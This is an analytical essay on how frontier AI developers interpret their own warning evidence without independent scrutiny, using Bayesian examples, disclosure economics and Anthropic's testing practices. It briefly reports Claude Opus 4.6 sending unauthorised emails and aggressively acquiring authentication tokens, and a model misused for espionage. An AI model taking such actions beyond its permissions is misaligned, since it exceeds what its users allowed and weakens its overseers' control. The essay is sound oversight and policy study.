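# AI developers interpreting their own warning signs without independent scrutiny

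## What developers see first, and who decides what it means

Frontier AI developers, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They run their models before anyone else does, so they are the first to see signs that a new model might be dangerous. A test may suggest that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or engineers may notice that it gets round its restrictions. People outside the company usually cannot run the model at that stage to check, so the company has to work out what the sign means and decide whether to tell anyone.

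Warning evidence is a test result, incident or staff report that can reasonably be read as showing that a model is more dangerous than people had assumed. There is often a less alarming reading too. Self-interpretation means that the developer alone decides which reading is right. The decision affects the developer's revenue, reputation and competitive position. The developer may still decide correctly, but outsiders have little way of telling.

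### Models at work inside the company

Developers start using a model well before they release it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Their study, written mostly by staff of the AI testing group Apollo Research, collected the few examples then public. One was GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before customers could use it. In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues add a newer example, Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities that was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

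Developers never release some of their models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic has no plans to release but that its staff use heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps by itself).

Developers keep a new model internal partly out of caution, since testing and fixing it takes weeks or months. The other reasons are commercial. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has, so a model that can do some of their work may be worth more to the company if it is used internally than if it is sold. Selling the model also lets competitors use it. If the first company to reach some level of ability takes most of the market, withholding the model may make sense.

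The version a company uses internally may also differ from the one it releases to customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems write experimental code or launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the most important internal uses as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and safety research. The last two directly affect the evidence of warning signs. A model that helps evaluate its successor, for example, helps produce the evidence the company will use to judge that successor.

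### What people outside can see

Once a model is on sale, a company no longer controls what the world learns about it. Users complain, academics test it, journalists write about it and competitors examine it. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces none of these signals. Information about the model then comes from the company, mostly when the company chooses to share it.

Stix and colleagues extend this point with a rough calculation. They assume that better algorithms currently cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, a threefold gain. Then they suppose that using an internal model for AI research raises the yearly gain to ninefold. A year's progress at the old pace would then take half a year, since 9^0.5 = 3. Because all of this gain comes from software, there would be no new data centre for outsiders to notice. They write that such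 a leap "may not produce any externally visible warning shots".

The ninefold figure is an assumption and not a measurement, and the authors are open about how little public evidence they had. Much of their account of internal practice describes what companies could be doing. Some of it has also aged. When they wrote, in April 2025, it was unclear whether companies assessed their internal models in any systematic way. Anthropic has since begun to publish assessments that cover models it runs only internally, and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI passed in 2025, obliges developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. But according to Kwon and Casper those summaries are confidential, leave out the underlying test data, and come with no mechanism for anyone independent to verify them. Outsiders hear more about internal models than they did in 2025, and they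 still hear most of it from the developer. (Leaks to the press and government testing bring out some findings by other routes.)

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two good reasons not to publish everything: some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Stix and colleagues largely agree. They recommend "targeted transparency", in which a company gives details of its internal models to government agencies and to the staff who use them, but gives the public only an outline. They worry that publishing the details would speed up the race between companies.

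### What a warning looks like

The most familiar warning comes from a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do in a field where ability could be dangerous, such as virology, hacking or AI research. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's full ability. They can write better instructions, give the model tools, let it try many times or train it a little on similar tasks. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out.

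Once a model passes nearly everything in a test, the test cannot measure further improvement. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in ability.

Odd behaviour in training or early use is harder to score. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to finish a task. In internal pilot use, the model had also aggressively acquired authentication tokens, the credentials that let software into other systems. This could be the behaviour of an over-eager assistant or an early form of something worse. Anthropic described the model as at times "overly agentic" and put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible",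 but someone else could look at the same behaviour and be more worried.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts an incident from Anthropic's August 2026 report. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop the company's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Those figures measure exposure, but the danger depends on who the people were and what they asked, and Anthropic holds the records.

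The last kind is a report from an employee, such as an engineer who thinks colleagues botched a test or accepted a risk without proper review. Whether such a report gets past a manager depends partly on the law. SB 53 protects certain employees who speak up, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's RAISE Act, a similar law.

### The documents that carry the conclusion

Most of what the public gets to read comes in three kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's abilities and the safety tests the developer ran. A safety framework is a policy that sets out in advance which dangers the company will watch for and what it will do about them. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are due. A risk report is a developer's argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose.

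Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a safety framework, and its threshold for automated AI research is unusually specific. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as met if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason. That is a good deal more definite than "very capable". Even so, the policy treats the threshold as met "if we determine" that one of these things is true, and "we" is Anthropic. (The same policy argues that third parties should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.)

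The company's risk reports present its final judgments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, runs to more than a hundred pages on four categories of danger and sums up each in a few words, such as "very low". In August the company raised its rating for misaligned models (those that pursue aims their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and that one-word change is the part most people will hear about.

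### Observation, interpretation and decision

The statement "The model is safe to release" combines an observation, an interpretation of it and a decision, although it sounds like a single finding. A hypothetical case helps to separate the three.

Suppose a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can break into a well-defended company network with little human help. The developer builds 50 practice networks and tests its new model on them. The new model gets into 11, up from 4 for the previous model. When a tester gives it better tools and ten attempts at each network, it gets into 19.

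The model broke into 11 networks under the plain settings and 19 under the generous ones. These counts are observations, and two people who distrusted each other could agree on them if both had the logs.

The counts alone do not show whether the model has crossed the threshold, and reasonable analysts can interpret them differently. One analyst notes that the practice networks had no security staff watching them, so real break-ins would be harder, and concludes that the model falls short. Her colleague notes that a few days of extra effort raised the count from 11 to 19 and that a determined attacker would spend longer. He concludes that nobody can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

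The company then decides whether to release the model, hold it back, release it with hacking requests blocked, or keep using it internally under closer watch. The interpretation alone does not determine this decision. A cautious company might accept the calmer reading and still wait a month for more tests, while a company under pressure might accept the worrying one and release the model anyway, reasoning that rival models are just as good.

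Now suppose the system card's only sentence on the subject is that the model does not cross the hacking threshold. That sentence is an interpretation, but it reads like a measurement. Readers could not learn from it about the 19 or the disagreement between the two analysts.

Established risk management separates these steps more carefully. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out the usual order: fix the criteria, identify the risks, analyse their likelihood and severity, evaluate them against the criteria, then reduce them. These stages do not exactly match observation, interpretation and decision, because "evaluation" includes deciding whether a risk is acceptable. But the practice of setting criteria before seeing results still applies. Frontier developers have partly adopted it by writing thresholds in advance, though the two analysts in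 the invented case also had a written threshold and still disagreed about whether the model had crossed it.

### Four checks that may be missing

When only the developer interprets its own warning signs, nobody outside checks how it got from the 19 to the published sentence. Four kinds of check could do this, and they catch different mistakes.

An independent outside reader goes through the logs, test reports and memos behind the published conclusion. In the invented case, this reader would find the second run and ask why the system card left it out. The reader can also spot confident conclusions that rest on little evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this kind of work on Anthropic's February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had hit their ceiling, so the company's finding about Opus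 4.6's ability to automate research rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff members.

Replication means that someone else repeats the same test on the same model. It catches errors in the observation itself. For example, the scoring software may have counted failed break-ins as successes, or three of the networks may have had a password left in a text file. Someone who only read the records could easily miss these errors, because the records would contain them too.

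Adversarial review is examination by people whose task is to find what is wrong with a conclusion. They can accept every number and still object to the reasoning. For example, the first analyst assumed that security staff would make a large difference. If nobody has measured that difference, the reassuring interpretation rests on a guess, and a reviewer will probably notice this sooner than someone waiting to launch the product.

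Access to the model lets outsiders run tests that the developer never thought of or did not care to run. With another week and better tools, the count might reach 30. Reading could not reveal that result, because nobody has produced it yet. Charnock and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which government testers given non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters found ways past them, and the companies used those findings to strengthen the filters. The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) complains that until recently outsiders often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release, even though some of the most severe risks may arise during earlier internal use.

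When only the company sees a warning, the public has to rely on what the company reports. The record so far does not justify dismissing those reports. Anthropic raised its own risk rating and disclosed that its own filters had failed, and neither can have been pleasant to publish. But those admissions don't reveal any warnings that a developer saw, judged harmless and left out. Reassuring reports are harder to assess. A developer with a safe model would state in its system card that the model does not cross the threshold, but so might a developer that had explained away a warning.

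## How much a report from an interested party should change your mind

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a developer's report is as evidence. It is the probability of the report if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is safe. A report with a ratio of 1 should not change a reader's estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the estimate should change.

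Bayes' rule does the conversion:

odds of danger after the report = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new models are dangerous and the other 800 are safe. Someone reads each model's test results and either raises an alarm or gives a reassurance.

In the first case, a neutral reader raises an alarm for 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones, giving 160 correct alarms and 40 false ones. An alarm therefore raises the estimate of danger from 20% to 80%. (By Bayes' rule, odds of 1 to 4 times a ratio of 16 give odds of 4 to 1.) The reader gives a reassurance about the other 800 models, 40 of which are dangerous, so a reassurance lowers the estimate to 5%.

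Now suppose the reader wants good news, perhaps because she works for the developer and the launch is next month. She doesn't lie, but she needs stronger evidence before raising an alarm. She raises one for 20% of the dangerous models and 1% of the safe ones, which makes 40 correct alarms and 8 false ones. Her alarm raises the estimate to 83%, slightly more than the neutral reader's does. She reports the other 952 models as safe, but 160 of them are dangerous, so her reassurance lowers the estimate only to 17%.

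An alarm from the interested reader is as reliable as anyone else's, but she rarely raises one. She gives reassuring reports on four in five dangerous models, while the neutral reader does so for one in five.

A developer that gains from alarm has the opposite problem. If it raises an alarm for 90% of 200 dangerous models and 50% of 800 safe ones, it produces 180 correct alarms and 400 false ones. An alarm therefore raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous to only 31%. The developer's reassurances are as reliable as the neutral reader's.

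| Who reads the results | Alarms if dangerous | Alarms if safe | Estimate after an alarm | Estimate after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reader | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Reader who wants good news | 20% | 1% | 83% | 17% |
| Developer that gains from alarm | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |

The 83% assumes that wanting good news suppresses false alarms at least as strongly as correct ones. Suppose the second reader still raised false alarms for 5% of safe models, for example because of a faulty automatic check that she couldn't overrule. She would then produce 40 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so only half of her alarms would be correct.

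In 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert modeled how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice, and found that it can make sense to listen to a biased adviser even when neutral advice is no harder to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied his model to foreign policy. She argues that a leader can learn of trouble from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation in a way they can't from a neutral adviser's.

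The invented numbers show how this can change a decision. Suppose a regulator initially puts the chance of danger at 5% and will step in only if her estimate passes 50%. The same alarm would raise her estimate to 46% if it came from the neutral reader and to 51% if it came from the reader who wanted good news, so she would step in only in the second case.

### Which way a developer's interest points

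Outsiders can apply this only if they know which row of the table a developer belongs in, and people who follow the industry disagree about that.

Some critics think developers gain from alarming reports about their own models, because a model that can break into government networks sounds worth paying for. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that some researchers saw one of Anthropic's 2025 warnings as a marketing tactic to make AI seem more capable than it is.

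Others think the aim is favourable regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture (bending the rules in its own favour). A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people who wanted regulatory capture were scaring the public with dubious studies so that rules would wipe out open-source models. LeCun had a stake too, since Meta gave such models away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already answered the charge in October, saying that startups were among the company's most important customers and that it had no reason to harm them.

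The opposing view is that warnings cost developers money. A developer whose model crosses a threshold must build stronger safeguards, which takes time, and customers may go to a rival in the meantime. Legislators may also quote the developer's report when they draft new rules. The events of 2026 give this view some support. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, a decision that means giving up sales. It is also hard to see what Anthropic could have gained by disclosing the lapse in its bioweapon filters.

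Both sides are probably right about some warnings. A developer risks little by saying that AI will soon be a formidable hacker, and the claim makes its product look good. Admitting that it botched its own safeguards is embarrassing and doesn't help it sell anything. A warning about a particular model falls somewhere in between, because it shows off the model's power but could also lead to restrictions on it. It makes more sense to ask how much a given report hurt the developer's interests than to try to settle whether developers in general welcome alarm.

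An alarm is much weaker evidence if an outsider has even a little doubt about whether the developer gains from good news or from alarm. With the same invented numbers, an outsider who is certain that the developer wants good news raises her estimate to 83% after an alarm. If she is 90% sure of this and thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer gains from alarm, her estimate reaches only 53%. If she thinks the two are equally likely, it reaches 35%. The differences are this large because developers that gain from alarm raise so many false ones.

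### The espionage report of November 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of its model Claude. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Anthropic reported that a group labelled GTG-1002 had manipulated the company's coding tool into trying to break into around 30 targets, and that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the intrusion work by itself. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* adds that Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, and that the claimed targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

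CyberScoop found some security specialists who thought the report confirmed existing fears about AI-enabled hacking and others who thought it was misleading. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that the report left little room for outside validation. It contained no indicators of compromise, the digital traces attackers leave that other organisations can search for in their own systems.

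Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that, without indicators in the lab's report, defenders could not tell whether the same campaign had also hit them. He contrasted the report with a recent advisory on Chinese state-sponsored espionage from the US government's cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, which gave detailed indicators.

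PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* recounts that Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs. Another researcher, Daniel Card, dismissed Anthropic's report as marketing, and a consultant quoted in The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value".

Some of these complaints are about whether the report was true, and others are about whether it was news. If Beaumont is right that existing tools could do all of this, the report could be entirely accurate and still give little evidence of new danger. Murray's complaint about missing indicators is more basic, because it concerns whether anyone could check the report. Indicators could have helped a victim confirm that an attack took place, but they wouldn't have shown how much of the work the model did. Measuring that requires the logs and a decision about what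 to count, since a human who makes a handful of choices while a model runs thousands of commands has done a tiny share of the actions but may have done a large share of the thinking.

Anthropic's interest in the report was mixed too. The company was admitting that attackers had abused its product, but the executive summary opens with its "sophisticated safety and security measures" and describes them as generally effective. Anthropic's accompanying post also presents the case as a follow-up to its recent argument that AI models had become useful for hacking and for defending against it. A reader who believed that developers hate bad news could treat the report like the 83% alarm in the example, while one who believed that they love publicity could treat it like the 31% alarm. Both could have done the arithmetic correctly, and nothing in the published evidence could have resolved their disagreement.

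### Why silence ought to give bad news away

Anthropic at least published something. If a developer publishes nothing, outsiders should in theory think worse of it. The reason, given in *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, is that nobody should expect a piece of information to shift their estimate in a particular direction on average. If seeing a car advertisement makes someone think better of the car, learning that the company chose not to show one should make them think worse of it. Likewise, if publishing a test result would have reassured outsiders, the lack of a published result should worry them.

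Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box containing anywhere from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this and gains nothing by being vague, so the buyer learns the true number.

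Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product. The salesman can always show everything, so he will never accept a lower estimate of his product than the full data would support. But buyers who reason correctly are right on average. If they never underestimate a product, they can't overestimate one either, so every estimate must match the full data. These buyers assume that anything the salesman holds back is as bad as it could be, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

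If AI developers were in this position, outsiders would need only a law against lying, and they could conclude that any missing test score was bad.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that each item she hasn't seen is no better than the worst one she has seen. Her position is closer to that of someone reading a hundred-page risk report, but she still knows how many items the salesman started with. Milgrom notes that nobody may be able to verify how much data a salesman holds, but leaves that case to others.

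### When outsiders don't know what the developer knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. He answered that investors often can't tell whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look the same as one with no news.

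Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test always distinguishes them from the safe ones. Developers run it on 60% of their models and publish only good results. They therefore stay silent about all 200 dangerous models and the 320 safe models they didn't test. An outsider who hears nothing about a model should put the chance that it is dangerous at 38%, up from 20%.

A developer with a bad result does far better by staying silent, which leaves outsiders believing there is a 38% chance of danger, than by publishing, which would raise that to 100%. This hurts developers that hadn't run the test, because outsiders now suspect their models more than the original 20% would justify. If outsiders knew that developers tested 95% of models, silence would imply an 83% chance of danger. If they knew that every model had been tested, silence would imply that the model was certainly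 dangerous. A public list of the tests a developer had run, even without the results, would therefore make its silences much more informative.

A developer may report no result because it didn't run the test, or because it is withholding the result for security or commercial reasons. Both explanations are innocent, so readers can't assume that silence means a bad result. Security or commercial reasons may be the true explanation in most cases and still let developers hide bad results in the rest.

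### Choosing the test that will look good

A developer can publish every result it has and still mislead people by choosing what to test. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models this as a game between a researcher who wants a new treatment approved and an evaluator who wants to approve it only if it works well enough.

In the model, a treatment may work in Milan, in Copenhagen, in both or in neither, with a 50% chance of working in each city. The researcher secretly learns whether it works in one of the two cities. If it does, she runs her trial there, and if it doesn't, she runs it in the other city. The trial treats one patient, who has a 50% chance of being healthy even without treatment. The patient scores one point for being healthy anyway and another if the treatment works in that city. The evaluator sees the score and estimates the treatment's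 average effect across both cities.

If the researcher had picked the city at random, a score of 2 would put that estimate at 3/4 and a score of 0 would put it at 1/4. When the evaluator knows that she picked the city to suit herself, a score of 2 puts it at only 2/3, but a score of 0 puts it at 0, because she did her best to avoid a failure and got one anyway. As in the example of the reader who wanted good news, the favourable result should change the evaluator's mind less than it would have if the choice had been random, and the unfavourable result should change it more.

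The researcher can end up worse off as well. Suppose the evaluator will approve the treatment only if her estimate is above 0.7. A good score from an honest trial would have persuaded her, but no score from a hand-picked one can. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis. Both sides would be better off if the researcher could commit herself not to look in advance, but as soon as the evaluator trusted her she would be tempted to look. (The effect depends on what the researcher manipulates. If she assigns healthier patients to the treatment instead, an evaluator with high standards can actually benefit.)

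A developer could do something similar, for instance by testing a model's hacking ability on the kinds of network where the model had done badly in early trials. Outsiders should then discount a low score, but it is less clear whether they would. Another paper, *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection*, had people play the game. Those playing researchers manipulated the sample as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed significantly from its predictions, and the researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample. If readers of safety reports behave like those evaluators, selective testing may benefit developers even where the theory predicts that it will backfire.

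### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Grossman's seller tells the truth because the buyer can open the box and count the contents. Anyone with the logs can similarly check a developer's claim that its model broke into 11 practice networks. A claim of "very low risk" is more like Grossman's example of a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" is too vague.

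His remedy for such cases is a warranty. If the seller promises full compensation when the product breaks, the buyer no longer needs to know how good it is, and a seller who offers less reveals that his product is worse. A warranty might work for modest harms that a court could trace to a model, but it can't cover a catastrophe that costs more than the developer owns.

The theory also tends to assume that the listener knows the speaker's bias, but people dispute how biased AI developers are. Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (1999) studies the case where the bias is known and finds that a single biased expert withholds a lot of information. It also finds that adding a second expert with the same bias never helps, while adding one with the opposite bias always does, unless both are extremists. A rival developer that also wants to launch its models is therefore a poor choice of second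 expert.

Grossman assumed that buyer and seller would never deal with each other again, to make the temptation to hide things as strong as possible. AI developers publish reports repeatedly, so they should care about their reputation. But a developer's reputation for honesty is informative only if outsiders eventually learn whether its reports were right. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 per model when it is really 1 in 100. Ten releases would pass without a disaster about 90% of the time, against 99% if the developer had been correct, so ten safe releases would hardly help outsiders tell which estimate was right.

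Pavesi and Scotti (2017) describe another difficulty with repeated dealings, in which a politician doesn't know whether an adviser is competent or whether she favours an interest group. If a biased adviser gives honest advice, today's decision improves, but the politician learns nothing about whether to trust her next time. Similarly, a developer's candour about small problems is welcome but is weak evidence of how the developer would handle a large one.

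That leaves penalties for lying. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This should make invented test scores rare. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and without that exemption it would punish honest mistakes. The exemption would also protect the reader in the example who wanted good news. She missed 160 dangerous models, but she believed every reassurance she gave, as people with a stake in a conclusion often do.

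## Where judgement enters between an observation and a published conclusion

Testing a model involves many choices with no single right answer, so a developer that wants a reassuring result can usually get one without lying. The developer has to pick the test, decide how hard to push the model, and decide what score would be worrying. If the model does so well that the test stops being informative, the developer has to find other evidence. That can mean asking staff what they think, going back to some of them to check their answers, and summarising the answers in a sentence. The developer may also reword the threshold that the testing was meant to assess. A small bias in each of these choices can turn worrying observations into a reassuring conclusion without anyone noticing their own bias.

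Outsiders can see these choices only when a developer describes them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 200 pages long, and many of the criticisms of Anthropic's testing rely on what the company disclosed there. A company that published only its conclusion would have given critics much less evidence.

### Picking the test

Anthropic left some biology tests out of the system card because its previous model, Opus 4.5, had already hit the ceiling on them. Its reason was that the tests could no longer show whether a model was dangerous or safe. It expected to drop most of its automated tests of AI research for similar reasons. Each decision is sensible, but if a developer keeps retiring the tests its models pass, most of those left will be ones they still fail. A reader who counts passes and failures will think the models weaker than they are.

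This can happen without anyone intending it. A team close to a launch will tend to drop an old test, which takes a moment, and put off building a harder one, which takes months.

### How hard to push the model

In one of Anthropic's research tests, a model tries to make a piece of low-level code run faster. The company estimates that a 200-fold speed-up represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40. Opus 4.6 reached at most a 190-fold speed-up with the company's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427-fold. By Anthropic's estimates, the same model therefore matched less than 8 hours of expert work with the standard scaffold and more than 40 with the experimental one. Anthropic published both figures and took the gap as a sign that its tools were limiting the model.

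Outside testers have found similar gaps. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, collected several. Anthropic had reported a score of 0.21 for its Claude Sonnet 3.6 model on some AI research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind recalculated its own result on an AI research test to allow for several attempts, and the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Stein-Perlman said he had cherry-picked these cases, so they don't show how far off a typical result is. He accepted that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but objected that Meta's tests could not have established that.

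A team's stake in the result can affect elicitation by influencing when the team stops. If it hopes to launch next week, it has little reason to keep testing after a low score. After a high score, it will probably look for a bug in the scoring, and sometimes it will find one. If teams check high scores more carefully than low ones, they will fix a larger share of the errors that made the model look dangerous than of those that made it look safe, even if every fix is correct.

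Time pressure makes this worse. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the tests of Opus 4.6, and it warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It also made some cautious choices, such as testing several versions of the model from different stages of training, including some without safety training, and taking all their scores into account.

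### What counts as passing

In one of Anthropic's trials, PhD-level experts used Opus 4.6 to write step-by-step instructions for reconstructing a virus that is hard to make. Graders counted the critical failures in each set, out of a possible 18. Fewer failures mean a more helpful, and so more dangerous, model. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 would be an important sign of rising ability. For Opus 4.6, it lowered that threshold to 1.8. It said that, after more analysis and advice from experts, it thought the lower figure better reflected how hard it is to turn a written protocol into laboratory work.

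People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, so the model fell short of both lines and the change made no difference. It could matter later. A future model that brought the average down to 3 would have counted as a warning under the old line and would not under the new one. (Comparing models is hard here too. The average had been 8.4 with Opus 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5, but the three groups had two, four and three days to work. As Anthropic acknowledged, some of the differences may come from that.)

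People tend to re-examine a threshold when results get near it, and by then everyone involved knows which answer would be convenient. The new threshold may still well be better than the old one.

Some tests have no threshold. On a set of unusual biology questions, Opus 4.6 scored 60%, while biology PhDs who tried a subset scored 14%. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear what a passing score would be, and it did not treat the test as strong evidence that the model was safe.

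Stein-Perlman found that the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models' abilities weren't too dangerous. The companies usually didn't explain how they got from the scores to their conclusions, or what score would have changed their minds. OpenAI, for example, said that its models did not succeed often enough at professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, although one of its systems had solved 70% of them. Its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI did not explain why the model was still below its threshold. Stein-Perlman found low scores more persuasive. He thought DeepMind's hacking results did suggest that its model was safe, even though DeepMind hadn't stated its threshold.

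Without a clear threshold, the conclusion depends heavily on the burden of proof. In *Claude Mythos*, a blog post on the system card for Mythos Preview, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the test results were consistent with the model being unable to replace an entry-level researcher, but objected that they did not rule out that it could. If a developer asks only whether a reassuring interpretation is possible, the answer will nearly always be yes.

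### When the tests run out

When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, the company's threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of one of its entry-level, remote-only researchers. On one set of tests, a score below 0.6 would have shown that the model was under the threshold, and a score above 0.6 called for a closer look. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. It also passed the cutoffs for most tasks in another set.

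Anthropic could have treated the threshold as crossed at that point. Instead, it looked for other evidence and relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff. It had good reason to ask them, because the tests covered short, well-defined tasks, while the job involves weeks of vaguely specified work. People who had watched the model attempt such work knew something the tests couldn't measure.

A developer's stake in a launch can easily influence how it interprets staff opinions about a model. Checking whether a score is above 0.6 takes no judgement, but opinions have to be collected and interpreted, and the people doing that know which result would let the launch go ahead. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi responded to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey with "Yikes", though he still thought that Anthropic was right to release the model and that every other developer's system was worse.

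Anthropic had less at stake than usual in this case, because concluding that the model had crossed the threshold would have required little extra work. The company would have had to meet a security standard that it already applied to the model, and to publish an argument that it had the risks from misaligned models under control. It called its case for ruling out the capability "more tenuous than for any previous model" and decided to publish such an argument anyway.

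### The survey

Anthropic asked the 16 respondents whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of its models, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic argued that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but admitted that people who haven't used a model much will struggle to judge it. Both ways of choosing the sample are defensible, and the new one produced more modest estimates of how much the model helped.

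Eleven of the 16 people asked thought a replacement was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic hadn't decided beforehand how many yeses would settle the matter. It wrote only that it would expect a model over the threshold to get many of them, across most or all parts of the company, so it had to judge for itself whether five out of 16 counted as "many".

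METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) includes details that Anthropic had not published, because Anthropic gave METR the questions. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at one in a thousand. METR concluded that, based on this question alone, the risk could be anywhere between 0% and 50%. It recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in a number.

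The survey's wording was also slanted. Its opening line told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to mention the purpose, but plausible that the framing nudged people towards answers that would rule the capability out. It classed the framing and the small sample as minor issues, and the missing low option as a significant one.

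The survey can produce a "no" without anyone having designed it to. A team that already believes the model falls short will naturally word the question around what the model lacks. If the team cares only whether most people think the model has crossed the threshold, 50% will seem like the obvious cutoff.

### Asking only some people again

Several of the five who gave the more worrying answers had also said things that seemed inconsistent with them; some, for instance, thought the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic questioned all five again but did not put the same questions to the other eleven. It reported that each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

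A hypothetical example shows what one-way follow-up can do. Suppose that 6 of 16 people think a model could do the job, 10 think it couldn't, and a fifth of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. On average, the survey then records 6.8 yeses, 2 of them mistaken, and 9.2 noes, 1.2 of them mistaken. Suppose also that a second conversation always reveals what a person really thinks.

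| Whom the company asks again | Yeses in the final count |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.8 |
| Everybody | 6.0 |
| Only the people who said yes | 4.8 |
| Only the people who said no | 8.0 |

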